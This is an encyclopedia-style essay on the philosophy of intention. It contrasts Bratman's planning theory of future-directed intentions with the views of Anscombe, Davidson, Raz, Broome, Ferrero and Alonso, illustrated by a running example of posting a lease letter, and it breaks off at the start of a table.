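# Future-directed and present-directed intentions: how a settled plan leads to action without renewed deliberation

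## Intending to act later and intending to act now

An intention is the state of mind of someone who has settled on doing something. Philosophers of action sort intentions by the time of the act. A future-directed intention is an intention to do something later. A present-directed intention is an intention to do something now, and it starts and guides the action. Much of the modern work on the subject comes from the American philosopher Michael Bratman. Since the early 1980s he has defended the planning theory, according to which intentions are distinctive states of mind whose main role is to serve as parts of plans. The theory is meant to explain how people can decide something in advance and then, when the time comes, usually do it without deliberating again.

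Ana has a letter to send, renewing the lease on her flat. On Monday she decides to post it on Thursday on her way home from work, and on Thursday she does so without reconsidering. After deciding, she has to plan the means, which include buying a stamp, putting the letter in her bag and taking the street with the postbox on it. She has to hold the intention through Tuesday and Wednesday, while she is mostly thinking about other things. On Thursday she has to recognise that the moment has come, and then act. Any of these stages can fail while the others go well. Ana could drop the plan on Wednesday for no good reason, or keep it until Thursday and then walk past the postbox.

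### Wanting, predicting and intending

A belief is a state of taking something to be true, as when Ana believes that there is a postbox on her way home. A desire is a state of being drawn towards something. Philosophers use the word very widely, though Donald Davidson, whose papers shaped much of this debate, preferred the term "pro attitudes". In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he counts urges, moral views, economic prejudices and passing fancies as pro attitudes, along with ordinary wants. He notes that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing that it would be worth doing. Deliberation is weighing reasons for and against options in order to decide what to do, as Ana did on Monday, perhaps for ten seconds.

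Ana presumably wants to post the letter, in this wide sense of "want", even if the errand bores her. But wanting to do something is different from intending to do it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that he might want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing he can't do both, without being irrational. It would be irrational to *intend* both, because plans are useful for coordinating one's activities only if one can carry them out together. Even a person's strongest desire need not be an intention. On Wednesday Ana could want to spend Thursday evening with a friend more than she wants anything else, and still not have settled on doing so.

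An intention also looks much like a prediction about oneself. Ana says "I'm going to post it on Thursday", and her sister, who knows her, says "She's going to post it on Thursday". Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher whose book began the modern discussion, looked for the difference in how a speaker would back up the statement. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that grammar can't separate the two, because the same sentence can be a prediction on one occasion and an expression of intention on another. If a student says "I am going to fail this exam" as a prediction, she will back it up with evidence, such as how little work she has done. If she has decided to fail, she will cite whatever makes failing attractive to her, such as the look on her father's face.

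Davidson makes the same point with the example of a sailor. A squall is coming, capsizing would be bad, and reefing the mainsail will prevent it. These are good reasons for the sailor to intend to reef the sail, but by themselves they are no reason to believe that he *will*. They become evidence only when combined with facts about his psychology, such as that he has noticed the squall and would rather not go into the water. Some philosophers reply that an intention is a special sort of belief about one's own future, one that doesn't rest on evidence. Davidson answers that how a person came by a belief has no bearing on what would count as a reason for it, so reasons for intending to act still differ from reasons for believing that one will.

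A weaker claim, which is harder to refute, is that an intention isn't a prediction but always comes with one, so that Ana can't intend to post the letter without believing that she will. Paul Grice pointed out how odd it sounds to say "I intend to go to the concert" and then add "I may not be there", on the grounds that the police may have jailed the speaker by then. Davidson thinks this speaker has said something accurate but misleading. Telling somebody "I intend to" usually entitles them to think the speaker expects to do it, but on his view that implication comes from the telling, and a person can have the intention without the belief. Bratman gives a more everyday example. He might intend to stop at the bookstore on the way home while knowing that, once on his bike, he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He doesn't believe that he won't stop, but he doesn't believe that he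 will either, and stopping is still his plan.

That seems right about the bookstore, and it would be right about Ana if she regularly carried letters around for a week. But Bratman claims only that such cases make the belief requirement far from obvious, and many philosophers still accept the requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). The contrast between reasons for acting and evidence about what one will do is better supported than any verdict on whether intending to act requires believing that one will.

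### Anscombe's three guises

The word "intention" applies to Ana in three ways. On Monday she expresses an intention for the future. On Thursday she posts the letter intentionally, and she posts it with the intention of renewing her lease. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) opens with these three uses: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. Few people believe that the word simply has three meanings, as "bank" has two, so there should be some account of what the uses have in common. The obvious way to give one is to treat one use as basic and explain the others in terms of it.

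Anscombe focuses on action. She defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in roughly the sense of asking for the person's reason. The question does not apply if the person answers "I didn't know I was doing that", or to the muscular jerk people sometimes have when falling asleep. It does apply if the answer is "for no particular reason". Her most famous example is a man at a pump. He moves his arm up and down, and in doing so he pumps water, replenishes the supply of a house, and poisons the people living there. If he means to poison them, each later description in this series gives an intention he has in doing what the earlier ones describe. Anscombe argues that it is a mistake to look for the real intention in some prior inner act that sets his arm moving.

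Anscombe returns to intention for the future only near the end of *Intention*, in section 50, where she argues that what she has said about present action also applies to future action. "I'm going to post it on Thursday" expresses an intention when the same question "Why?" applies to it.

Later philosophers tend to list the first of Anscombe's three headings as *having* an intention to do something. *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* (2017) objects that she listed the *expression* of one, as when someone says "I'm going for a walk". The difference matters because the later version puts a state of mind on the list from the start, and Anscombe's followers disagree with Davidson and Bratman mainly about whether philosophers need such a state to explain the other two headings.

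### Davidson and the squirrel house

Davidson also began with action. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", his paper of 1963, he proposed that when people act for a reason they have a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that what they are doing is of that kind, and that this pair causes the action. Ana drops the letter into the box because she wants to renew her lease and believes that posting the letter will do it. Knowing this much, one knows the intention with which she acts. The phrase "the intention of renewing her lease" doesn't name a further item in her mind. Davidson called it "syncategorematic", meaning that it does its work only as part of a longer phrase: it gives a fuller description of the posting in terms of her reasons. The attraction is economy. One can explain intentional action with desires, beliefs, causes and the actions themselves, and without any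 mysterious acts of will. (He later came to doubt that anyone could spell out *how* the pair has to cause the action, since a desire and a belief can also make a person so nervous that he does the thing by accident.)

On Tuesday, Ana is at the dentist and hasn't bought the stamp. She intends to post the letter, but there is no action yet that the phrase "with the intention of renewing her lease" could redescribe. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson calls such cases "pure intending" and gives the example of someone who intends to build a squirrel house. This person may never have deliberated about it or consciously decided on it, and may never start building. It is hard to deny that the intention is a state of some sort, and an account that explains intention entirely by redescribing actions cannot explain that state.

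The problem also affects cases where the agent has already begun to act. Davidson thought it incredible that a state of intending should exist before an action and then play no part in it. Someone writing the word "action" first writes the letter "a", and while she does so she intends to write the "c" next. Her attitude to the rest of the word is hard to tell apart from the pure intention she had just before she started writing. Almost everything people do takes time, so nearly every action includes something like pure intending. When Ana walks towards the postbox on Thursday with the letter in her hand, her attitude to posting it is much the same as it was on Tuesday, though she is now closer to doing it.

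Davidson considers several accounts of what sort of state intending is. He sees no harm in calling *forming* an intention an action, but this explains very little, because the state of intending would just be whatever results from coming to intend. He rejects the idea that forming an intention is like making a promise to oneself. Promises depend on public conventions, and a person who changes her mind about Thursday doesn't normally owe herself an apology. The sailor example rules out the view that intending is believing that one will act. Intending isn't wanting either, since Davidson wants to go to London next week and thinks he could, but doesn't intend to because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more.

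He concludes that an intention is a kind of value judgement. A desire for something sweet corresponds to the judgement that an action is desirable *in so far as* it is the eating of something sweet. If the sweet were poisoned, there would also be a judgement against eating it. An intention, by contrast, is an "all-out" judgement that an action of that sort is desirable, given everything the person now believes about how things will be.

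In 1963 Davidson took acting with an intention as the basic notion and assumed that intending would be simple to understand in terms of it. "I was wrong", he writes in the introduction to his collected essays. He had found intending the hardest of the three notions, and it now seemed to him the one on which the others depend. His work on it had also partly undermined his claim that "the intention with which" refers to no state at all. He still placed intentions in the same broad family as wants and felt duties, distinguished by the unconditional form of the judgement that expresses them.

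Some of Anscombe's followers think Davidson should have kept resisting the idea that intention is a separate state of mind. Ana can naturally say on Tuesday, "I'm posting the letter on Thursday", and the philosopher Michael Thompson takes this use of the present tense as a clue that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, however faintly. A man can be crossing the road even if a car hits him at his first step, so someone can be in the middle of an action without having got far with it. On this view, there is no *pure* intending, in the sense of intending without having begun to act, and so no need for a separate state of mind to explain it.

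The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several difficulties for Thompson's view. A plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow requires no preparation. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn would be on the way to doing something she can no longer do. People also intend *not* to be hit by a car, or to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio, and in these cases it is unclear what action is under way. This last difficulty looks the most serious. It isn't absurd to say that Ana is "on the way" once she has bought her stamp, but it is a strain to say so when she is in the dentist's chair.

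### Why Bratman starts with the future

Bratman's example is a car. He may intend to start it later today, or he may intend to start it now. The first is a future-directed intention and the second a present-directed one, and neither guarantees that he starts the car, since the battery may be flat. ("Now" is a little loose here. Starting a car takes a moment, so even the present-directed intention reaches slightly into the future.)

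Bratman suggests that anyone who wants to know what intentions are should look first at future-directed ones, even though the intention to act now might seem simpler. While he is turning the key, it sounds wrong to say that he *intends* to start the car, because he is already starting it. He doesn't conclude from this that there are no present-directed intentions, but he takes it as a hint about where to begin. He notes that this approach breaks with a tradition going back to Anscombe.

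Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) describes what tends to go wrong when theorists of intention start with action. Suppose a man raises his arm to signal for a cab. He wants to signal and believes that raising his arm will do it. Theorists who start with this case are tempted to say that his intention is just the right connection between the desire, the belief and the movement, a view Bratman calls a "glue theory". When they then turn to the man's intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, they naturally try to build that out of desires and beliefs as well, and never ask what role the intention plays in the days before the flight.

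Bratman gives two reasons why people settle things in advance instead of waiting until the time comes to act. First, deliberation takes time and effort, and the moment of action is often a bad time for it. Deciding earlier lets the thinking people do now shape what they do later. Second, people have to coordinate, both with others and with themselves. His spouse can arrange to meet his flight only if he has already planned to take one. Similarly, having settled on Thursday, Ana can tell her landlord when to expect the letter, and she needn't argue the matter out with herself at six in the evening when she is tired. Future-directed intentions serve these purposes long before any action starts, and a theory of the action alone leaves them out. Bratman thinks that even vocabulary can obscure them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an intention on which one hasn't yet begun to act a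 "bare intention", which makes it sound like an action with something missing.

None of this proves that intentions are a distinct kind of state. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* defends the reduction that Bratman rejects, and addresses the three facts that Bratman thinks it can't explain, which are that intentions control conduct, have inertia, and feed into further practical reasoning. Bratman's choice to start with future-directed intentions also leaves a question open. People do many things intentionally without planning them, like waving back at a friend across the street, and if intentions are parts of plans, it isn't obvious why waving back must involve an intention. This matters less for someone like Ana, whose intention on Monday is plainly part of a plan and who needs it to still be effective on Thursday.

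When the time for acting comes, Bratman says, what was a future-directed intention becomes a present-directed one, though philosophers disagree about whether that is one state carrying on or a second state taking over. They disagree about names too. In the 1980s and early 1990s several of them drew a line in roughly this place, and Nanay (2018), in *Perception is not all-purpose*, sets their terms side by side:

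| Philosopher | Before the time of action | At the time of action |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Bratman | future-directed intention | present-directed intention |
| John Searle | prior intention | intention in action |
| Myles Brand | prospective intention | immediate intention |
| Alfred Mele | distal intention | proximal intention |

According to Nanay, the intentions in the right-hand column all set off the processes that produce the movement. Beyond that, the terms don't quite match. Bratman distinguishes intentions by when the person intends to act, while Searle distinguishes them by whether they come before the action or belong to it. So in the instant before Ana's hand moves, her intention to post the letter right now is present-directed for Bratman but arguably still a prior intention for Searle.

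Bratman also objects to Searle's second term. One of Searle's arguments that every intentional action involves an intention uses William James's case of a patient with an anaesthetised arm, who thinks he is raising it when he isn't. Philosophers commonly use that case to argue for volitions, the acts of will that some of them believe accompany everything done on purpose. Bratman grants that the case may show that something like a volition is present. But he sees no argument for identifying it, as Searle does, with a present-directed intention, the same sort of state that can be part of a plan for the day.

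## How a decision ends deliberation

Until she decides on Monday, Ana is asking whether to renew the lease. Afterwards she asks when to post the letter, whether she has a stamp and which way to walk home. These questions arise in earnest only once she has answered the first. Philosophers call this change *settling*, which means deciding a practical question so that one treats it as closed. Ana can still reopen the question, but she now needs some occasion to do so, which she did not need before she decided.

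Settling a question differs from merely ceasing to think about it. If the phone had rung while Ana was weighing the rent against the short walk to work, she would have stopped deliberating without deciding, and the question would have come back when she hung up. She can also settle the question without being certain, and may still think that moving out would have been nearly as good.

Bratman describes an intention as a commitment with two sides. He uses the word "commitment" in a thin sense. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, notes that in ethics the word mostly has to do with endorsing a norm, but an ordinary intention, such as to buy a stamp, requires little endorsement. One side of the commitment concerns action, because an intention controls conduct. If Ana still intends to post the letter on Thursday evening, she will normally do so, or at least try to, unless something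 like illness or weakness of will prevents her. A desire to post it would not control her conduct in this way, since it would have to compete with her other desires.

Ana's intention also serves as a fixed point in her reasoning before she acts. On Bratman's view, as Alonso (2020) summarizes it in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, someone who intends to act is disposed to regard the matter as settled until the time comes, to work out how to do what she intends, and not to consider incompatible options. If a colleague offers Ana a lift on Thursday, she asks whether they will pass a postbox rather than comparing the comfort of the car with the value of keeping her flat.

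In principle, either side could occur without the other, though neither alone is quite what people mean by having decided. A hypnotist might get Ana to walk to the postbox at six on Thursday without her having thought about the letter since Monday, in which case she probably wouldn't have bought a stamp. Or she might buy the stamp and tell the landlord to expect the letter, then on Thursday start deliberating from scratch about whether to renew at all.

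### Choosing between equal options

Someone who thinks intentions are just desires and beliefs could accept much of this, and add that what Ana calls settling is wanting one thing most and believing she will do it. That is harder to maintain when options are tied. Suppose Ana can walk home by Mill Street or Church Street. They are equally long, each has a postbox, and she likes them equally well. Her desires don't favour either street, and neither do her beliefs, since she knows she will take one but has no evidence about which.

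Philosophers name choices between equally attractive options after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher whose name became attached to the story of a donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. People can pick one option anyway. Ana picks Mill Street and tells her sister to meet her by the postbox there. She still thinks Church Street would have been just as good, but she now plans and acts differently. Bratman cites this ability as one reason to treat intentions as distinct states of mind.

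The same case is hard to reconcile with Davidson's proposal that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable. If the judgement has to rank the action above its alternatives, Ana never makes one in favour of Mill Street. If it only has to rank the action as at least as good as the alternatives, she makes one in favour of each street, but she doesn't intend to take both.

One possible reply is that picking Mill Street makes Ana want it slightly more, and this stronger desire leads her to take it. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, finds hints of this in J. David Velleman, who suggests that a decision tilts the balance among a person's motives. But this desire would be peculiar, because it would appear when she picks Mill Street, without her having noticed anything new to like about it. It would also make her treat the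 matter as closed, which makes it hard to tell apart from an intention.

One could also say that her belief changes, because she now expects to take Mill Street. On the ordinary view of belief, this reverses the order of explanation, since she expects to take it *because* she has picked it. Velleman's bolder version treats an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation, which Ana may adopt without prior evidence because adopting it will make it come true. The tie is a much smaller problem for that version than for the simple one.

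Ties are also less helpful for explaining why a decision should still matter days later. Ana's choice of street was arbitrary, so on Thursday she could switch to Church Street without rejecting anything she thought on Monday. If her sister is waiting in Mill Street, Ana has a reason to go there, but that reason comes from their arrangement. Ferrero concludes that tie-breaking can't be the model for decisions in general, most of which aren't between equally good options anyway. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Bratman's use of the case. Showing that intending differs from wanting and believing requires only some cases in which they don't coincide, and experimenters have found ties useful for the same reason.

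### A reason to stop looking for reasons

In the 1970s the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that decisions are a special kind of reason. Ordinary reasons, such as a short walk to work, count for or against doing something. An *exclusionary* reason is a reason to disregard some of those ordinary reasons. It doesn't outweigh them, because it isn't weighed against them. According to Ferrero, who adopts and revises the idea, Raz developed it mainly to explain authority and norms. For example, an employee whose manager has told her to order blue paint may think green would look better and still have good reason not to act on that opinion.

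On this proposal, Ana's decision gives her both a reason to post the letter and a reason to stop looking for further considerations and weighing them. Raz calls such a pair a "protected reason".

Suppose Ana has decided to renew her lease, and then hears that a flat across the road has a slightly bigger kitchen. She can admit that kitchens bear on where to live and still not weigh this one. If her decision were just a strong reason to renew, she would have to compare it with the bigger kitchen and find the kitchen less important. People usually dismiss this sort of news without making that comparison, because they've already decided.

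Wednesday is more difficult. Suppose the council announces that it will demolish Ana's building. If her decision excluded every other consideration, she would have a reason to ignore the demolition. That is absurd, so the exclusion must have limits. And if she made the decision at two in the morning after a bottle of wine, it's hard to see why it should give her any reason to stop thinking.

So Raz's idea describes how a decision works when it has legitimate authority, but something else has to explain when it has that authority. Ferrero points out that a sovereign's commands could give people reasons with the same structure on different grounds. Raz did mention possible grounds for decisions, including that the earlier judgement is evidence of what one ought to do, that it helps with coordination, and that deliberation has to end somewhere. Ferrero objects that Raz never singled out the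 ground that gives decisions their distinctive authority.

### The bootstrapping objection

Bratman raises an objection to any view on which decisions create reasons. Suppose that on Monday, furious about a broken boiler, Ana had decided to give up the flat instead. She has nowhere else to go, and the reasons for staying are better. Say they have a weight of 8, and the reasons for leaving have a weight of 6. If the decision to leave adds a reason with a weight of 3, leaving now wins by 9 to 8, and a foolish act has become the reasonable one, although nothing about the flat, the boiler or the price of other flats has changed. Bratman calls this effect "bootstrapping" because the decision helps to justify itself.

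Giving the new reason less weight doesn't help much. With a weight of 1, the trick would fail here but still work wherever the foolish option was close enough behind.

The effects of a decision can change what a person has reason to do. Once Ana has given notice and the landlord has found another tenant, she had better pack. After deciding, people make arrangements that become harder and harder to undo. Bratman calls this the "snowball effect", a name he credits to John Etchemendy. These reasons come from the arrangements, so Ana does not yet have them on Monday evening, before she has told anyone.

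Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, turns the objection into a dilemma. If the case for acting is still good when the time comes, and the agent can see this, a reason from her past decision is "one reason too many". If the case is no longer good, the extra reason would lead her to do something she shouldn't.

Bratman responds by denying that a decision supplies a reason of this kind. He thinks Ana's intention normally lasts from Monday to Thursday because people have habits and dispositions that keep them from reopening what they have settled. Her intention to leave affects how she thinks about other matters, so she looks at advertisements for flats and loses interest in new curtains. But it adds nothing to the case for leaving. Had anyone asked on Tuesday whether she ought to go, the right answer would still have been no, by 8 to 6. This blocks the bootstrapping but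 leaves the question of when it is reasonable not to reconsider, which depends partly on the drawbacks of reconsidering.

Ferrero worries about leaving so much to habit. A yawn unfolds by itself unless the person stops it. If following through on a decision were like that, Ana would be exercising control on Thursday only if she called the whole thing off. (He doesn't pin this picture on Bratman, who says himself that following through with a plan isn't like following through with a tennis swing.)

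John Broome, a British philosopher, also denies that a decision creates a reason to act, but he has a different account of what it does. As Ferrero explains it, the model comes from belief. Suppose that *q* obviously follows from *p*. Then there is something wrong with a person who believes *p* and doesn't believe *q*. It doesn't follow that believing *p* gives her a reason to believe *q*, because *p* may be false, and then she would do better to give it up. Rationality requires the combination, and there are two ways of complying. Broome calls this a "normative requirement", and he thinks that decisions to act at once work in the same way:

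- Rationality requires of Ana that (if she has decided to do something now, she does it now).
- Ana has decided to hand in her notice now.
- It does *not* follow that rationality requires Ana to hand in her notice.

The brackets show that the requirement applies to the whole conditional, so one can't detach the second half and treat it as a separate requirement. Because Ana can comply either by handing in her notice or by dropping the decision, the decision doesn't support the foolish act.

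This answers bootstrapping very cleanly for decisions to act now. Decisions to act later are harder, because a person can decide something on Monday and change her mind by Thursday without being inconsistent. Broome accepts this and weakens the requirement for future-directed intentions, so that a person has to carry them out unless she repudiates them. Repudiating an intention isn't irrational, though Broome isn't entirely clear about whether he means this to hold for all decisions or only for those made for no particular reason. But she has to do it deliberately, by thinking about the intention at least for a moment and distancing herself from it.

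Broome explains causally how a decision leads to action. People tend to keep their intentions until they carry them out, and without this tendency they could never finish anything that takes time. Ferrero objects that a decision then works like a lit fuse, which Ana can put out but needn't do anything to keep burning. Another explanation is that Ana acts to avoid being inconsistent, but then we need to know what is inconsistent about ignoring a decision she made three days ago. She could also meet the consistency requirement equally well by acting or by giving up the intention, whereas her past decision seems to favour acting. This last problem looks the hardest to solve, because the same symmetry makes the requirement immune to bootstrapping.

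### Ferrero on dividing the work of deliberation

Ferrero wants an account on which Ana is in charge on Thursday as well as on Monday. His example is a philosopher who decides to spill some ink during tomorrow's lecture because it would illustrate her main claim about intentional action. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk into the inkpot at the right time, but then spilling the ink won't be under her control. She could hire someone to kill her if she fails to spill it. She would still have a choice, but her reason for spilling the ink would have nothing to do with the lecture. Or she could simply decide, and then spill the ink tomorrow because it still seems a good way of making the point. Ferrero argues that an ordinary decision depends on the reasons for the act lasting and on the person continuing to appreciate them.

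Someone who could see all of her reasons at a glance, whenever she liked, would hardly need past decisions. She would reach the same conclusion every time she asked, and she could safely tell other people what to expect. Ferrero counts her as settled on what she will do, even though her earlier conclusions have no influence on her later ones. Real people can't work everything out again each time, so he separates *discovering* one's reasons, which is laborious, from *accepting* them, which takes little effort. Memory saves Ana the discovering. On Thursday she mainly retains the conclusion that the letter is to be posted, as something already judged correct, rather than the fact that she decided on Monday to post it. She still has to accept the conclusion, and normally she does this just by not objecting.

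Ferrero uses the same distinction to answer Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a gambler who has sworn to give up gambling. When he gets another chance to play, the gambler realises with anguish that nothing is stopping him, because his resolution is now only a memory. Ferrero grants that a past decision has no force until the person accepts it again. But he thinks Sartre is wrong to treat the memory as only a record of past ideas and feelings, because it also preserves a conclusion about what to do.

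In 2006 Ferrero found every standard account of decision-based reasons wanting. By 2010 he accepts a reason of this sort, built on Raz's model, and supplies the grounds that he thinks Raz left unsorted. He calls the arrangement a division of deliberative labour across time. On Thursday, Ana may treat Monday's decision as standing in for the one she would make now, and act on it without weighing anything else, provided that Ferrero's four conditions hold:

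- When she decided, she wasn't suffering from a disqualifying defect such as irrationality or weakness of will.
- Her circumstances for deliberating were good enough on Monday and haven't improved since.
- On Monday she judged the matter from the point of view she has on Thursday, with the same basic cares and values.
- She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion again if she deliberated now under conditions as good as Monday's.

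The words "as good as Monday's" matter because at six on Thursday Ana is tired, and if she deliberated then she might well talk herself out of renewing. This doesn't count against her decision, because the test is what she would conclude with Monday's clear head. It even makes relying on the decision more sensible. But if she learned about the demolition on Wednesday, she now knows something important that she didn't know on Monday, and she should set the decision aside. The furious decision to leave also gives her no reason to go, because she wasn't thinking straight when she made it and wouldn't make it again. Ferrero's reason is therefore absent in the case that made bootstrapping look absurd.

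A mistake that Ana would repeat is a harder case. Suppose she misread a clause of the lease on Monday and would misread it the same way on Thursday. The conditions seem to hold, so she seems to have a valid reason to do something she shouldn't. Ferrero could correctly reply that thinking again wouldn't have helped her, but this does more to justify her reliance on the decision than the decision itself.

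Ties are also a problem for Ferrero's account. If Ana reconsidered her choice between Mill Street and Church Street, there would be no reason to expect her to pick Mill Street again, so expected agreement can't be what supports that choice. Ferrero recognizes this and treats such choices separately. His central idea therefore fits least well in the cases that most clearly show that settling on an option is distinct from wanting it.

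The account is harder to defend when people forget their reasons. Suppose that on Thursday Ana remembers that she is to send the letter but can't recall why she chose to stay. Ferrero can partly explain this case, since remembering a conclusion is supposed to spare her the full case for it, and people hold many beliefs whose evidence they have forgotten. But suppose the landlord then mentions that the rent will go up by five per cent. If Ana didn't allow for that on Monday, she has learned something new and ought to think again. Otherwise nothing has changed. Because she has forgotten her reasons, she can't tell whether she allowed for the increase. She therefore can't tell whether Ferrero's conditions hold, and can rely only on her general record of deciding sensibly.

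*Diachronic agency and practical entitlement* traces the agent's entitlement to act at the appointed time to the sequence that leads from deliberation to action, which preserves the warrant she had at the start. On such a view, sound deliberation on Monday could support Ana's action on Thursday even if she were unable to repeat it. The drawback is that once she has forgotten how she made a decision, she may not be able to tell whether it was sound or careless.

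Velleman worries more generally that starting from stable reasons means assuming away the conflicts between present and future selves that make commitment interesting. Ferrero answers that people have devices for dealing with their own expected unreliability, including some resolutions, but that an ordinary decision isn't one of them. He adds that if human beings turn out to be mostly unstable, genuine decisions will be rare. This is consistent, but it is a large concession. Ferrero also thinks that settling things in advance does more than save effort. In *What good is a diachronic will?* (2008), he argues that the capacity to do so makes possible activities with a radically new structure in time.

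### Alonso on relying on an intention

Ana also relies on Monday's decision when, on Tuesday, she books a decorator for the spring. The booking makes sense only if she will still have the flat, which requires her to post the letter. She is building a new plan on the assumption that her earlier intention will succeed. Alonso sets out to explain the authority an intention has to support further plans in this way, but not why she should post the letter on Thursday.

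The obvious explanation is that Ana believes she will post it. Velleman argues that no other explanation works. If a man is agnostic about whether he will be in Chicago on Saturday, Velleman sees no reason for him or anyone else to plan on his being there. He concludes that intending to do something involves a commitment to its being true that one will do it. Bratman can't accept this, because he allows people to intend things without believing that they will succeed, like the cyclist who may forget to stop at the bookstore. He replies that intentions normally *support* such a belief, since they control conduct and tend to persist. Where the belief is missing, he suggests that people make conditional plans, such as a game if they get to Chicago and dinner at home if they don't.

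Alonso thinks that this leaves out how people often *rely* on doing something without believing that they will do it. A man intends to spend the weekend in Chicago and then hears that airline workers are considering a strike. He no longer believes that he will get there, though he doesn't believe that he won't. He can still buy a ticket for Saturday's basketball game and start working out how to reach the stadium, and in doing so he relies on getting to Chicago.

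Reliance, as Alonso understands it, resembles belief in that a person who relies on something reasons, plans and acts on the premise that it is so. But a belief is correct if it is true, whereas relying on something is correct if it guides one's thinking in a way that serves one's ends. A mathematician can rely on a statement she thinks false to derive a contradiction from it. A climber who relies on a rope needs it to hold, but he doesn't need enough evidence to believe that it will. He needs an end, such as getting down the rock, and good reason to think that relying on the rope will serve that end, and he must lack sufficient evidence that the rope will break. People can also decide to rely on something, but they can't decide to believe it.

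This explains how an intention can support further plans without bootstrapping, even when its success is in doubt. Ana's reliance on posting the letter gives her a premise for thinking about decorators without adding to the case for renewing the lease. Alonso's earlier paper, *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, applies the same idea to settling itself. On the traditional view, Ana takes herself to settle by intending whatever she *believes* her intention settles. Alonso replaces that belief with reliance.

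John Brunero defends a version of the view that a person can plan by simply going by the odds. His example is a basketball player who sees a teammate about to shoot and positions himself for the rebound. The player clearly isn't planning on the shot going in. Alonso replies that the player is relying on its missing, and that planning "in light of a probability" remains obscure until someone says which premise the planner uses. He accepts that probabilities and stakes may lead a person to rely on something, but argues that people usually lack the time to calculate them. Once someone has bought a ticket, Alonso says, he is reasoning from the premise that he'll be there, whatever probability he would assign to it.

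The account is less convincing when the belief is present. Alonso holds that reliance replaces a belief as soon as the belief starts to frame someone's planning. But if Ana is quite sure that she will post the letter, her belief seems able to frame her planning on its own, and it is unclear what would show that reliance had replaced it. His conditions are also permissive, since he suggests in a footnote that it may be enough to think there is *some* chance of success. That leaves almost nothing to rule out reckless plans except the requirement that relying should serve one's ends, and Alonso says little about how to weigh a good outcome against poor odds.

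Ana's forgetting why she decided to stay is less of a problem here than it was for Ferrero. She can book the decorator without remembering her reasons, as long as nothing suggests that she won't post the letter. The reasons may still matter indirectly, because a person who can't remember why she is doing something may be easier to talk out of it. If Ana knows this about herself, she has some evidence that she won't post the letter.

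## How an intention shapes further planning

By Monday evening Ana has decided to post the letter on Thursday, but she doesn't yet know where she will buy the stamp or which bag she will take to work. She has a *partial plan*, one that fixes an end and leaves some of the means and details for later. This is usually sensible because, as Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, people have limited knowledge and limited time to think. Things may change before Thursday in ways Ana can't foresee, so working out on Monday which side of the street to walk on would probably waste effort.

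A plan can be partial because it leaves some time unfilled. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a woman plans a lecture, a meeting and picking up her child from school, but hasn't decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. A plan can also leave open how she will do something. She intends to pick up a book at the bookstore, but hasn't decided which route to take or which credit card to use. She can leave the time before the school run unplanned, but she has to choose a route if she is going to get the book.

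The shop that sells stamps near Ana's office is closed on Thursdays, so she needs a stamp by Wednesday. She forms an intention to get one on Wednesday and another to put the letter in her bag on Thursday morning. These are sub-plans, and they can have gaps of their own, such as whether to pay in cash. She takes it for granted that she will post the letter and plans backwards from that.

### Consistency and coherence

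Planning in stages works only if the parts of the plan fit together, and Bratman has defined several ways they can fail to fit. A person's intentions are *weakly consistent* if she could combine them all into one internally consistent plan, which is roughly a plan that could be carried out in full. Ana's intentions to see the dentist on Tuesday and post the letter on Thursday are weakly consistent. If she intended to post the letter on Thursday and also to keep it in her desk until Friday, her intentions would conflict whatever else was true.

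An agent's intentions are *strongly consistent* if she could combine them all into a plan that is consistent with her beliefs. Roughly, it must be possible for her to carry out the whole plan while her beliefs are true. Suppose Ana intends to work until seven on Thursday and then catch the last collection. These intentions are weakly consistent, because she could carry out both if there were a collection at eight. If she believes there is one, they are also strongly consistent, even if she is wrong. If she believes the last collection is at half past six, they are not strongly consistent.

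Strong consistency doesn't require confidence. The cyclist who may forget to stop at the bookstore can satisfy it, since nothing he believes rules out his stopping. But the standard applies to all of a person's intentions together, so Ana could violate it with three errands even if she had time for any two of them. (Bratman also relies on strong consistency in an argument about a video game, which is meant to show that people can do something intentionally without intending that very thing.)

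Leaving a plan's details open makes it easier to keep the plan consistent with others. As Bratman and colleagues note, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but it needn't conflict with a plan merely to buy the book, since one could pay by card.

*Means-end coherence* requires Ana to fill in her plans with sub-plans about means and preliminary steps that are at least as extensive as she believes she now needs to do what she plans. On Monday, her plan to post the letter is coherent even though she has no idea where she will get a stamp, because she has until Wednesday to settle that. Her plan is incoherent if, on Wednesday, the last shop is about to close and she believes this is her last chance to get a stamp, yet she still intends to post the letter and does not intend to get a stamp.

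A person can be incoherent in this way without being inconsistent. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, gives the example of Alice, who intends to pass a test and knows that she must study to pass it, but doesn't intend to study because it has slipped her mind. Her intentions and beliefs may all be consistent with one another. Her plan still lacks a step she knows is necessary, and her failure to notice this doesn't excuse her.

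### The filter of admissibility

When Ana looks for ways to fill a gap, her other plans limit what she considers. Bratman calls this a *filter of admissibility*. In his own example he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and needs to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he is planning to meet an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is inadmissible. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

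The filter can remove most of the options. Suppose Ana can think of five ways to get a stamp on Wednesday:

| Way of getting a stamp | Conflict with Ana's existing plans |
|---|---|
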